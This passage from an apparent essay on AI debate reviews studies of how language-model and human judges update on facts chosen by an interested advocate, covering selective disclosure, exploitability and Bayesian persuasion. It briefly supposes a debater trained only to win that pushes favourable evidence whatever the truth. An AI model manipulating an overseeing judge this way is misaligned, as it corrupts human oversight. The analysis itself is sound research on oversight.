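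When a judge states its probability after each turn of a debate, some of the change over the first few turns may come from the repeated questions rather than from the debate. An experimenter can measure this effect by adding a condition in which the judge answers just as often but sees no facts.

### What training on Bayesian answers repairs

Models can learn to update better. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which the user preferred. It has to infer the user's preferences from these choices.

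One study compared three versions of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the task of recommending flights to a user. One version had no special training. Another had learned to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, including the wrong ones, and the third had learned to name the flight the user preferred. The version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on the true answers. The version without special training was close to the 33 per cent expected by chance.

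A model learns more from a Bayesian adviser's imperfect recommendations than from the true answers, probably because the recommendations depend only on what the model has seen so far. The true answer in the first round depends on preferences that the model cannot yet know, so training on it rewards lucky guesses.

Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read an approximation of the correct Bayesian beliefs from the middle layers of both trained versions. The approximation was closer in the version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations than in the one trained on true answers. Transferring the first version's beliefs into the second improved the second, but it still did worse than the first. Training on the Bayesian's recommendations had therefore improved both the model's beliefs and the way it turned them into a recommendation. The evidence about how the model uses its beliefs is still incomplete,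 since no single layer or word position accounted for the whole effect.

This training teaches a model to learn from a user who picks the flight they like best, but not to allow for someone who picks evidence to influence the model. It could teach that only if the ideal Bayesian that supplies the training answers also took into account how the evidence was picked. None of the experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues includes an advocate.

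### Changing what the judge reads

Fact-checking experiments come closer to a debate judge's situation. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used two versions of Qwen 3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to judge 300 real claims for which people had collected evidence. Each claim had two equal-sized packets of passages. One mixed the evidence collected for that claim with passages about other claims, and the other contained only passages about other claims. The models could judge that a claim was supported or refuted, that the evidence was conflicting, or that there was not enough information.

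| Number of claims, out of 300 | 9B judge | 27B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decided with the evidence withheld | 43 | 21 |
| … and agreed with the reference verdict | 27 | 17 |
| … and gave the same verdict as with the evidence | 33 | 17 |
| Correct with the evidence included | 186 | 156 |
| "Not enough information" with the evidence included | 93 | 151 |

A judge that relied only on its packet should rarely have reached a verdict when the packet lacked the evidence. But most of these verdicts were right, so the judges may have remembered the facts or found useful information in passages on related topics. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore warn against treating the verdicts as simple errors.

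On 33 claims, the 9B judge gave the same verdict with and without the evidence. A debater's choice of facts could have made little difference to those verdicts, so a test with selected facts that included many such claims could make a judge seem to account for how the facts were selected when its verdicts were already fixed before it saw them.

The 27B judge looks more careful, but it also declined to decide in cases where it had the evidence. One claim named two men who had gone to jail for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, while the 27B judge classed it as unverifiable. The larger judge decides less often, but on these results it is no better at detecting when something is missing. Both judges had their reasoning switched off, and the researchers had developed the prompt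 with the 9B model, so a different set-up might change the comparison.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which some models propose quotations for or against a claim and another model audits them. With the evidence withheld, the 9B version labeled the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals as refuted, based on a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, so a rule that limited debaters to true facts would not have prevented the mistake.

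Judges can reach a one-sided verdict even when they see the evidence on both sides. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges such evidence for 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting or cherry-picked. Although the prompt pressed the judges to answer "conflicting" in such cases, a panel of three models found for one side on 18.7 per cent of the claims. Four newer models, tested one at a time, did so on between 21.3 and 48.0 per cent. With a neutral prompt, the rates for the newer models rose to between 59 and 64 per cent.

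Xu then asked the newer models, in a fresh context, whether the same evidence contained material support for both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both quoted a passage for each side. The other two models failed a check Xu had set in advance, so their answers to this question are not reliable.

These verdicts do not all show bad updating. In Xu's opening example, the panel refutes the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, with a confidence of 0.96, although one item mentions a risk for lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. A judge could reasonably weigh both items and be nearly certain that the general claim is false. The label "conflicting" is a convention of the dataset, and no independent reviewers have confirmed it for these claims. The experiment does show that a verdict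 does not always reveal how much of the opposing evidence a model has detected. Verdicts may be especially misleading for weak judges, because *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* finds that weak models' actions are much less consistent with their underlying beliefs.

Xu more than halved the rate of one-sided verdicts for three of the four newer models by explaining one label more fully in the prompt. A study that tells a judge how a debater chooses facts should therefore try several wordings, since the judge might fail to adjust because the explanation was unclear.

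In two other studies, models give probabilities and receive outside evidence. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's probabilities for several candidate answers before and after it sees evidence about them. A fixed procedure builds this evidence from sources such as an automatic checker's scores and the relevance of retrieved documents. The experimenters therefore know how the evidence is produced, but they don't vary whose interests it serves.

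*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) has the design closest to the full test. A model estimates the probability that a scientific hypothesis is true, given between one and 16 experimental results from earlier studies, some for it and some against. A result's weight is the change it produces in the log-odds, so a result that moves the model from 0.50 to 0.75 has a weight of about 1.1. An experimenter could use these weights to build an advocate that shows only the results most favourable to the hypothesis, and compare its effect with that of a random selection of the same size. Each hypothesis is labelled by whether direct evidence supports it, so the experimenter could also match the cases to the model's priors.

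## How do people update on facts chosen by an interested party?

Economists have run experiments in which an advocate picks true facts from a pool of known size and a human judge states a probability. This experiment is missing for language models. People allow for the advocate's choice, but not enough, so on average their probabilities shift toward the advocate's side.

### Choosing balls from an urn

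*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In each round, a computer picked a red urn or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45 per cent of the balls carried the letter A, 25 per cent B, 20 per cent C and 10 per cent D. In the yellow urn, the percentages were 10, 20, 25 and 45. One student, the advocate, saw the colour of the urn and the letters on N balls drawn from it. The advocate could show up to K of those balls, unaltered, to another student, the judge, who then stated the probability that the urn was red. The advocate earned more when the judge stated a higher probability, while the judge did best by answering honestly.

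Judges knew the pool size, N, and that the advocate could show up to K balls. K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50. When N equals K, the advocate can only withhold balls, so a judge who sees all K knows they were not selected. When N is 10 or 50, the advocate can show only the best balls. Comparing these conditions separates the effect of selection from the effect of concealment.

How strongly three As favour red depends on how many balls were drawn. If only those three balls were drawn, the correct probability that the urn is red is 0.99. If an advocate picked them as the best three of ten, it is 0.93, because a yellow urn yields three or more As in ten draws only 7 per cent of the time. If they are the best three of fifty, it is 0.53, because a yellow urn yields three or more As in fifty draws 89 per cent of the time.

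Most advocates behaved much as this calculation assumes. When they could not select, they showed about two-thirds of the balls they were allowed to show. With ten or fifty balls to choose from, they showed at least 95 per cent of the permitted number, and the balls were much better. A minority, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, showed their best balls when the urn was red but often their worst when it was yellow. They made up 9 to 18 per cent of advocates in the three conditions for which the paper gives figures, and they earned less than advocates who showed their best balls whatever the urn's colour. A debater trained only to win might present the most favourable evidence whether or not its side was right.

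Judges became more sceptical as the pool grew. When shown a single A, they gave red an average probability of 0.82 if it was the only ball drawn and 0.64 if it came from fifty. Bayes' rule gives 0.82 for a random ball. If advocates always showed an A when they had one, the correct answer for fifty balls would be 0.50, because nearly every set of fifty contains an A, and 0.64 would be far too high. Because some advocates were deception-averse, the correct answer was somewhat above 0.50.

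To allow for such behaviour, Farina and colleagues compare each guess with how often the same message came from a red urn. Averaged over all messages, this benchmark equals the share of urns that were red, which should be about half. The average gap between guess and benchmark is therefore close to the average shift. The last two columns of the table show how the urn's colour correlates with the guesses of an ideal Bayesian who knew how the advocates behaved, and with those of the actual judges.

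| Most balls shown (K) | Balls drawn (N) | Average shift | Correlation, ideal judge | Correlation, actual judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.07 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | +0.12 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | +0.10 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.05 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | +0.05 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | +0.12 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

All six shifts are positive, although the one for three balls out of ten is marginally significant. Selection does not explain all of the shift, because judges who saw the only ball drawn also gave estimates that were 0.05 too high. When three balls were drawn and judges saw all of them, their estimates were 0.03 too low, which could be due to chance.

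When advocates with no room to select showed nothing, judges' estimates were too high by 0.10 with one ball and 0.15 with three. When advocates showed a full quota of selected balls, the estimates were too high by between 0.05 and 0.12. The errors were therefore similar in size, but selection causes more error overall because, with a large pool, judges see selected balls in almost every round.

Given the urn's percentages, a fully naive judge facing an advocate who always shows its best ball would shift by +0.27 on average with ten balls and +0.32 with fifty. The students' shifts were roughly 30 to 45 per cent as large. Similarly, regressions by Farina and colleagues found that, for messages of equal quality, judges facing the larger pools lowered their guesses by 64 to 80 per cent of the amount they should have.

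The average shift is a poor measure of how much a judge learns. It was the same whether advocates showed three balls out of three or three out of ten, but the messages were more informative with ten, because the best three are also evidence about the other seven. With three balls out of fifty, the messages were still fairly informative, largely because of the deception-averse advocates, but the judges missed most of that information.

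### Choosing where to run a trial

Judges in another experiment had to approve or reject a project instead of stating a probability. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a working paper by Degan, Li and Xie (2019), describes a researcher who wants approval for a treatment that has an independent 1/2 chance of working at each of two sites. The researcher runs a trial at one site, and an evaluator who sees only the result has to estimate the average effect across both. Before the trial, that estimate is 1/2.

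If the researcher picks the site blindly, a success raises the estimate to 3/4 and a failure lowers it to 1/4. Now suppose the researcher secretly learns whether the treatment works at one of the sites, runs the trial there if it does, and moves to the other site if it does not. The trial then succeeds three times in four. An evaluator who understands this should go to 2/3 after a success and to 0 after a failure, since a failure means that the treatment works at neither site. A naive evaluator still goes to 3/4 or 1/4, and its average estimate is

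3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625

which is an average shift of +0.125. This is the model's prediction for a naive evaluator, and the experiment cannot supply the matching figure for real ones. Approval shows only that the evaluator's estimate was above the cost of approving, so many different average estimates would fit the same decisions.

The evaluators' decisions show that they discounted successes too little. In theory, the researcher's secret knowledge should sometimes backfire, because an evaluator who suspects it will discount a success. In the 2019 results, researchers gained from it at every cost of approval. Evaluators also gained when the cost was low, because the researcher's knowledge made a failed trial more informative, but they lost when the cost was moderate.

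The published study, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), compares persuaders with and without private information, and human persuaders with robots. Robots are useful here because a judge has no reason to be generous to them, and they have no human motives for the judge to misread. The study again found that decision-makers adjusted too little for the persuader's choice of facts, although their decisions mostly changed across conditions in the direction theory predicts.

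### Reading silence

The simplest way to hide a fact is to say nothing, and the theory of unraveling predicts that a judge will treat this silence as the worst possible news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* with 324 people over 45 rounds. The advocate saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The judge then guessed the number. Advocates earned more when the guess was higher, and judges earned more when it was more accurate.

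Advocates reported more than 90 per cent of the 4s and 5s but fewer than half of the 2s and about a tenth of the 1s. When nobody received feedback, judges guessed that the hidden numbers were about 2.3 on average, but they actually averaged about 1.8. Judges knew that silence was bad news but underestimated how bad, so advocates did better by hiding a 2 than by reporting it.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, repeated the experiment without feedback and added a version with two secret numbers, in which the advocate could report both, one or neither. The researchers expected that a judge who saw only one number would wonder why the other was missing. Advocates expected this too. They predicted an average guess of 1.75 for a hidden number if they reported the other, and 1.97 if they hid both. They reported 33 per cent of 1s and 2s, compared with 17 per cent when there was only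 one number.

The judges were no more suspicious than before. After seeing one number, they guessed about 2.6 for the other, although its true average was 1.83. They often thought the hidden number might be higher than the reported one, but advocates who reported only one number chose the strictly higher one 78 per cent of the time. The judges treated an advocate's decision about one number as though it had no bearing on the other. Similarly, someone who hears an advocate talk at length about a company's sales in New York may fail to ask about its sales in Boston.

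Conservation of expected evidence applies to estimates of a number as well as to probabilities, so both experiments yield an average shift. The table gives this shift in points on the 1-to-5 scale, relative to the average of the numbers the computer drew. The last column gives the part of the shift that comes from rounds or numbers where the advocate was silent.

| Experiment | Average guess after silence | Average hidden number | Average shift | Part due to silence |
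|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, no feedback, fixed roles | 2.24 | 1.73 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Jin and colleagues, no feedback, changing roles | 2.28 | 1.80 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Jin and colleagues, feedback, changing roles | 1.90 | 1.68 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Farina and Leccese, one number | 2.25 | 1.79 | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Farina and Leccese, two numbers | 2.58 | 1.87 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

These shifts look small partly because most numbers were reported, which left the judge nothing to infer. Judges also made mistakes on reported numbers, and these affect the totals. With fixed roles and no feedback, for example, judges who were told that the number was 5 guessed 4.7 on average, which offset some of the error they made when no number was reported. The figures are approximate because the payments did not reward judges for guessing exactly the average of their beliefs.

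Jin and colleagues also looked for the source of the error by asking judges how often advocates had reported each number. With fixed roles, judges thought advocates holding a 2 had reported it 27 per cent of the time, when the actual rate was 42 per cent. They therefore overestimated how likely a silent advocate was to be holding a 2. Judges whose stated beliefs implied a higher hidden number also guessed higher, so at least part of the shift comes from a false belief about the selection rule, as with the naive judge in the three-fact example.

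Several remedies did little or nothing to help judges. Taking turns as the advocate made little difference, even though many people who seemed naive as judges hid numbers shrewdly as advocates. Multiplying the payments by ten did not significantly reduce judges' losses. Showing people how many times advocates in their session had reported and withheld each number did not help either. Among those who had received no other feedback, guesses after silence were 0.48 too high in the five rounds before seeing these counts and 0.56 too high in the five rounds after. An experimenter who tells a judge the selection rule, or even the frequencies it produces, therefore can't assume that the judge will use them.

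Judges became more accurate when they were told the secret number after every round, even if the advocate had hidden it. Their guesses after silence were 0.30 too high in the first 15 rounds but only 0.03 too high in the last 15. Without feedback, the error in the last 15 rounds was still 0.59 with fixed roles and 0.42 with changing ones.

The judges in the urn experiment also got full feedback, including the letters on all the balls the advocate could have shown, yet their errors remained in the last 15 of 30 rounds. They had less practice, but the evidence was also harder to learn from. A judge who guesses 3 and learns that the hidden number was 1 knows the guess was too high. But if a judge gives red a probability of 0.80 when it should be 0.55, the urn will still be red more than half the time, and each of those rounds will seem to confirm the guess. Debate judges usually face this second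 kind of evidence, and often nobody tells them the right answer.

### Facts that do not come to mind

People might fail to allow for hidden facts because the calculation is hard, or because they never think about those facts. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tried to find out which. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others at random if there were fewer than three. The program had no stake in the answer, and participants had to pass a quiz on its rule before they could start.

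Suppose the first number is 130, the participant guesses high, and the computer shows 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two hidden numbers must be below 100. Their expected average is 70, so the correct estimate is (520 + 140)/6 = 110, which is easy to work out for anyone who remembers that two numbers are missing.

Many participants averaged only the numbers they saw. Among those who followed a stable rule, 87 per cent either allowed for the hidden numbers exactly or ignored them completely. The average for such a group can look as if everyone makes a partial correction. Farina and colleagues similarly show that a mixture of fully naive and fully sophisticated judges could explain the pattern of errors in their experiment. If the average shift among told judges falls only part of the way to zero, the cause might be doubt or weak reasoning, but it could also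 be that some people correct completely and others do not correct at all. An experimenter can check by looking at each person's answers separately.

Enke has good evidence that the hidden numbers often do not come to mind. An on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut neglect by about half, though it gave participants no new information. Neglect also rose when the visible numbers were harder to average, even when each hidden number was certain to be 70 and correcting for it was therefore no harder. When the computer hid numbers at random, many people still averaged only the visible ones, although there was no selection to reason about. A judge busy following a complicated case may be especially likely to forget what the debater has left out.

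Pooling all the results would hide this neglect, as it hides the effect of opposed advocates, because the program pushes people up after a high first guess and down after a low one. After a high first number, the correct expectation for the average of all six numbers is 105. A participant who then averages only the visible numbers ends up at about 119 on average, a shift of +14. After a low first number the shift is −14, so the pooled shift is zero. A participant who allows for the hidden numbers has an average shift of zero in both groups.

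### Many weak facts

Even a judge who knows how the facts were chosen can give them too much or too little weight. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, both in laboratory tasks and in betting and financial markets. They explain that people know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they treat weak and strong evidence too much alike.

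Those results measure how far people move compared with Bayes' rule, but that alone doesn't determine their average shift. If a judge that overreacts starts at 1/2 and sees random facts that are equally strong in both directions, its exaggerated rises and falls cancel on average. An advocate's facts all point the same way, so the exaggerations add up.

Suppose a judge gives a claim a probability of 1/2, then sees ten facts drawn at random, each 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The judge's probability should rise to 0.86, but it will rise to 0.94 if the judge overrates each fact by half, measured in log-odds. A single fact as strong as all ten together should also raise the probability to 0.86, but a judge who underrates strong evidence by 30 per cent will reach only 0.78. An advocate facing a judge who makes both errors would do better to present ten small points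 than one large one.

Selection makes the error much worse, since weak facts are easy to find. Suppose the ten facts come from a pool of thirty, in which each fact is favourable with probability 6/11 if the claim is true and 5/11 if it is false. An advocate can then find ten favourable facts 99 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 94 per cent of the time when it is false. Seeing them should raise the judge's probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to 0.51. A judge who neglects selection and also overrates weak facts raises it to 0.94.

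The same pattern can produce an average shift in a judge who understands selection perfectly. When a lone advocate shows one fact out of three, a favourable fact is weak evidence and should move the judge from 0.50 to 0.58, while an unfavourable fact is strong evidence and should lower it to 0.11. With the same two errors in strength, the judge goes to 0.62 and 0.19 instead. A favourable fact appears five times in six, so the average posterior is

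5/6 × 0.62 + 1/6 × 0.19 ≈ 0.54

and the average shift is +0.04. The judge gains too much from the likely good news and loses too little from the rare bad news. Telling it the selection rule would not help, because it already knows the rule.

These figures depend on the sizes chosen for the two errors, and on the judge weighing the facts one at a time. A judge who weighs ten weak facts together as one strong case might underreact to the total. The experimenter can test this by giving some judges the facts one at a time, asking for a probability after each, and giving other judges the whole list at once.

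## When does a violation let a debater move the verdict?

Suppose a lone advocate earns a dollar times the judge's final probability. If the judge stayed at a prior of 1/2, the advocate would earn 50 cents. Against the naive judge in the three-fact example, it earns 61 cents on average, and the extra 11 cents correspond to an average shift of 0.11 in the judge's probability. By definition, the average shift under a debater's selection rule is how much the debater raises the judge's belief on average.

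A small average shift under random selection says little about this gain. Let u be the judge's posterior after a favourable fact, d its posterior after an unfavourable one, and f the share of cases in which the advocate shows a favourable fact. If the judge doesn't know who chose the fact, u and d are the same under every selection rule. When random facts are favourable half the time,

shift with the advocate = shift with random facts + (f − 1/2)(u − d)

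With three facts in the pool, f is 5/6, so the advocate adds a third of the gap between u and d. The naive judge's gap is 1/3, which gives the shift of 0.11. With ten facts, f is 0.99 and the shift grows to 0.16. So if such a judge passes the test when shown random facts, and responds to them in the right direction, an advocate will always gain by selecting which facts to show.

The simple advocate described earlier tries every fact on the judge and shows the one that produces the highest posterior. No other rule for showing a single fact gains more.

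### Betting against the judge

The court sold a ticket on Gaia's guilt and bought it back at a loss, which is a simple Dutch book. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) cites the philosophers Paul Teller, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms for the general argument against non-Bayesian updating. That argument also works when the judge's probability can fall as well as rise. Suppose the judge knows that an advocate will pick the best of three facts, and so expects a favourable fact five times in six, but still moves to 2/3 or 1/3 as the naive judge does. A bookie can then exploit the judge as follows.

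1. Before the judge sees the fact, the bookie pays it 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true.
2. The bookie also pays it 5.6 cents for a ticket that pays 33.3 cents if the fact is unfavourable. The judge considers this fair, since it expects an unfavourable fact one time in six.
3. After the judge has seen the fact, the bookie sells the first ticket back at the judge's new price, which is 66.7 or 33.3 cents.

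If the fact is favourable, the bookie makes 66.7 − 50 − 5.6 = 11.1 cents. If it is unfavourable, the bookie makes 33.3 + 33.3 − 50 − 5.6, which is also 11.1 cents without rounding. The profit is certain and equals the average shift. The general argument also covers judges whose errors cancel out, because the bookie can make the first bet conditional on a particular fact and refund it if another fact appears.

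A naive judge who believes the fact is random avoids the certain loss. It expects an unfavourable fact half the time, so it would charge 16.7 cents for the second ticket, which would eliminate the bookie's profit. But a bookie who knows about the advocate can skip the second ticket and still make an average of 11.1 cents per case.

The bookie in this argument bets both before and after the evidence arrives, sees the evidence, and knows the judge's mistaken belief. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer ask how much harm a less powerful adversary could do.

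### Overreaction and underreaction

In their model, a person privately sees a piece of evidence. An adversary then offers a menu of bets on the truth, and the person takes one or declines them all. The adversary knows the person's prior, how the evidence arises and how the person updates, but not which piece of evidence the person saw. The person is exploitable if the adversary can make the person's expected loss as large as it likes. Any positive expected loss is enough, because the adversary can multiply the stakes.

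von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that a person who overreacts to even one piece of evidence is exploitable, while a person who underreacts to every piece is not. The first result is easy to see when the person's posterior lies beyond all the correct ones. The adversary offers a single bet at a price just short of that posterior. The person accepts it only when they hold the extreme belief, and it is a bad bet whatever evidence they have seen.

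An underreacting person also makes mistakes, but their belief always lies between the prior and the correct posterior. If a bad bet looks good to them after one piece of evidence, it must also have looked good at the prior. The same bet is then good after some other piece of evidence, and the gain there outweighs the loss.

For a true-or-false claim, the overreaction result assumes that the evidence can lead to only two correct posteriors, as in the three-fact example. Under that assumption, a person is safe from exploitation if and only if they underreact to both pieces of evidence.

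Suppose the lone advocate picks the fact, and a separate adversary then offers the bets. The correct posteriors are 26/45 (about 0.578) after a favourable fact and 1/9 after an unfavourable one. A judge that answers 0.60 and 0.40 moves less than the naive judge, but it still overreacts to favourable facts, because 0.60 is above 0.578. The adversary can offer it dollar tickets at 59 cents. The judge buys them after a favourable fact, when they are worth 57.8 cents, and loses about one cent per ticket on average over all cases, or about $10,000 if it will buy a million tickets.

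A judge that answers 0.55 or 0.45 underreacts to both kinds of fact, so the adversary can't profit from it. Its worst error comes after an unfavourable fact, when it answers 0.45 instead of 0.11. If the adversary tried to exploit this error by offering tickets at 44 cents, the judge would buy after either kind of fact. It would lose 33 cents per ticket after an unfavourable fact but gain 14 cents after a favourable one, which appears five times as often, so on average it would gain 6 cents per ticket.

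The advocate still gains from this judge, whose average posterior is 5/6 × 0.55 + 1/6 × 0.45 = 0.533, a shift of +0.03. Conversely, a judge that moves 1.2 times the correct distance, answering 0.593 or 0.033, is exploitable even though its average shift with the advocate is zero.

| Judge | After a favourable fact | After an unfavourable fact | Average shift, random fact | Average shift, advocate's choice | Exploitable when the advocate chooses? |
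|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | +0.11 | Yes |
| Looks cautious | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.07 | Yes |
| More cautious | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | +0.03 | No |
| Selection-aware | 0.58 | 0.11 | −0.16 | 0 | No |
| Moves 1.2 times the correct distance | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0 | Yes |

The average shift and exploitability differ because they concern different adversaries. The adversary in *The Perils of Overreaction* chooses the decision that the judge faces but doesn't control the evidence. A debater chooses the evidence, while somebody else has usually chosen the decision. The stakes of a verdict are also fixed, so a debater can't multiply the judge's loss.

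But a debater knows which fact the judge saw. If the adversary with the 44-cent tickets knew this, it would offer them only after unfavourable facts, and the underreacting judge would lose 33 cents on each. Underreaction therefore protects the judge only against adversaries who don't know what the judge has seen.

Random variation in a judge's answers weakens even this defence. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend their results to people whose answers vary at random. These people are safe if every answer they might give lies between the prior and the correct posterior, but not if some answers fall outside the range of the correct posteriors. In the three-fact example, a favourable fact should move the judge by only 0.08. If a language model's answers vary by 0.1 from one reading to the next, it will often overshoot, even if it underreacts on average.

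### From belief to verdict

Most debaters care about the judge's probability only if it affects the verdict. Suppose the judge rules for a claim whenever its probability reaches some threshold. The table shows how often a lone advocate wins after picking the best of three facts. Half of the claims are true.

| Threshold | Selection-aware judge (0.58 or 0.11) | Naive judge (0.67 or 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
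| 0.30 | 83% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 83% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% |

The naive judge's error changes the verdict only when the threshold lies between the correct posterior and the judge's own. At a threshold of 0.60, the error wins the advocate five cases out of six. At 0.55 and 0.70 it makes no difference, although the average shift is +0.11 at every threshold. At 0.30 the error helps the advocate in a different way, because the judge gives an unfavourable fact too little weight to change its verdict.

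The selection-aware judge has an average shift of zero, but at a threshold of 0.55 the advocate still wins 83 per cent of the time. If the judge knew it was seeing random facts, it would rule for the claim half the time and be right in 67 per cent of cases. When the advocate chooses the facts, the judge is right in 63 per cent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how much a persuader can influence a judge who reasons perfectly. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.30 and convicts if it reaches 0.50. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result. The judge knows how the investigation works and what the prosecutor wants.

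With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is exactly 0.50, and the judge convicts all 60. The other 40 are certainly innocent. The average posterior is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30, so the judge conserves expected evidence while convicting twice as many people as are guilty. The judge reaches the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, the same as if it had acquitted everyone.

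The prosecutor gains because the verdict depends on a threshold. Bad news doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge was going to acquit anyway, so the best plan is to concentrate it in as few cases as possible and raise the judge's probability of guilt just to the threshold in all the others. If the prosecutor's reward were the judge's probability of guilt instead of a fixed amount for each conviction, no investigation could raise the average reward above 0.30. The same would hold for a debater whose judge conserves expected evidence under the debater's selection rule.

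Conservation does limit how often a persuader can win. Let p be the prior, s the average shift and t the threshold. The judge's posterior is at least t whenever it rules for the claim and at least zero otherwise, so the average posterior is at least t times the share of cases the persuader wins. Since the average posterior is p + s,

share of cases won ≤ (p + s)/t

With no shift, the prosecutor can win at most 0.30/0.50, or 60 per cent of cases. An average shift of +0.10 would raise the limit to 80 per cent. With no shift, raising the threshold for conviction to 0.90 would lower the limit to a third of cases. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation could then incriminate only about 3 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones. A stricter standard of proof can therefore force a persuader to provide better evidence, if the persuader is able to.

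Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must report every result, but a debater can hide some. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, prove that under certain conditions being able to hide results doesn't hurt the persuader, even when the judge expects selection and discounts what they show.

In their example, a seller has a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer wants it only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.75. The seller shows the buyer one test result, and the buyer doesn't know how many tests were run. Suppose the seller runs one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. Good products always pass a test, and bad ones pass one time in five. A pass on a randomly chosen test would raise the buyer's probability that the product is good to 5/6.

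The seller shows a pass if there is one, and a bad product produces at least one pass a third of the time. The buyer allows for this and raises the probability that the product is good from 0.50 to 0.75, just enough to buy. The seller makes a sale two times in three, which is the limit set by dividing the starting probability by the one needed to buy (0.50/0.75). Because the buyer allowed for selective reporting, the seller used a stricter test than it would have needed if it had to report every result.

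The result holds for the equilibrium that is best for the seller, and it requires that the seller can always run at least one test and is free to design the tests. A debater who can commission new searches or experiments has some of this freedom, but one who works from a fixed case file may not find facts of the right strength.

### Errors that help a persuader

de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extend the prosecutor's problem to judges who make mistakes. They consider updating rules that turn the correct posterior into a distorted one in a consistent way, so that the persuader can calculate what each result will do. The best judge for a persuader is a completely gullible one, who adopts any belief the persuader suggests, and the worst is one who never changes its mind.

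Between these extremes, the effect depends on how strong the evidence must be before the judge convicts. A judge who starts at 0.30 and moves only half the correct distance reaches 0.50 when the correct posterior is 0.70. The prosecutor can produce a correct posterior that high in at most 43 per cent of cases (0.30/0.70).

Base-rate neglect has the opposite effect. A judge with this fault gives its prior too little weight when combining it with new evidence. In a common model, the judge raises its prior odds to a power α below 1 before multiplying them by the strength of the evidence. The prior odds of guilt here are 3 to 7, or 0.43. With α = 1/2, the judge treats them as √(3/7), or 0.65, and convicts when the correct posterior is only 0.40.

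Correlation neglect, which means treating related pieces of evidence as independent, also helps the persuader. Suppose the prosecutor submits ten reports of the same test result, and the judge counts each as new evidence. The prosecutor can then choose a test that incriminates 92 per cent of innocent people, because ten reports of even such weak evidence raise the judge's probability of guilt to 0.50.

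| Judge, starting at 0.30 | Correct posterior needed to convict | Conviction rate | Average posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves half the correct distance | 0.70 | 43% | 0.30 |
| Updates correctly | 0.50 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Neglects the base rate (α = 1/2) | 0.40 | 76% | 0.38 |
| Counts ten copies as independent | 0.32 | 94% | 0.47 |

The judge who updates correctly and the judge who moves half the correct distance both have an average shift of zero, but they convict at very different rates. The other two judges convict more often because their average posteriors rise, which raises the limit on the prosecutor's success. De Clippel and Zhang cite a theorem by Levy and colleagues that a persuader with enough suitably chosen reports can get almost any outcome it wants from a judge who neglects correlation.

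A persuader who wants the same verdict whatever the truth never does better with a more conservative judge, but one who also cares about the truth may. In an example from *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, an employee, Abe, investigates a project for his manager. He wants to lead the project if it is sound and avoid it otherwise. The manager will give it to his colleague Bob if her confidence rises above 0.80.

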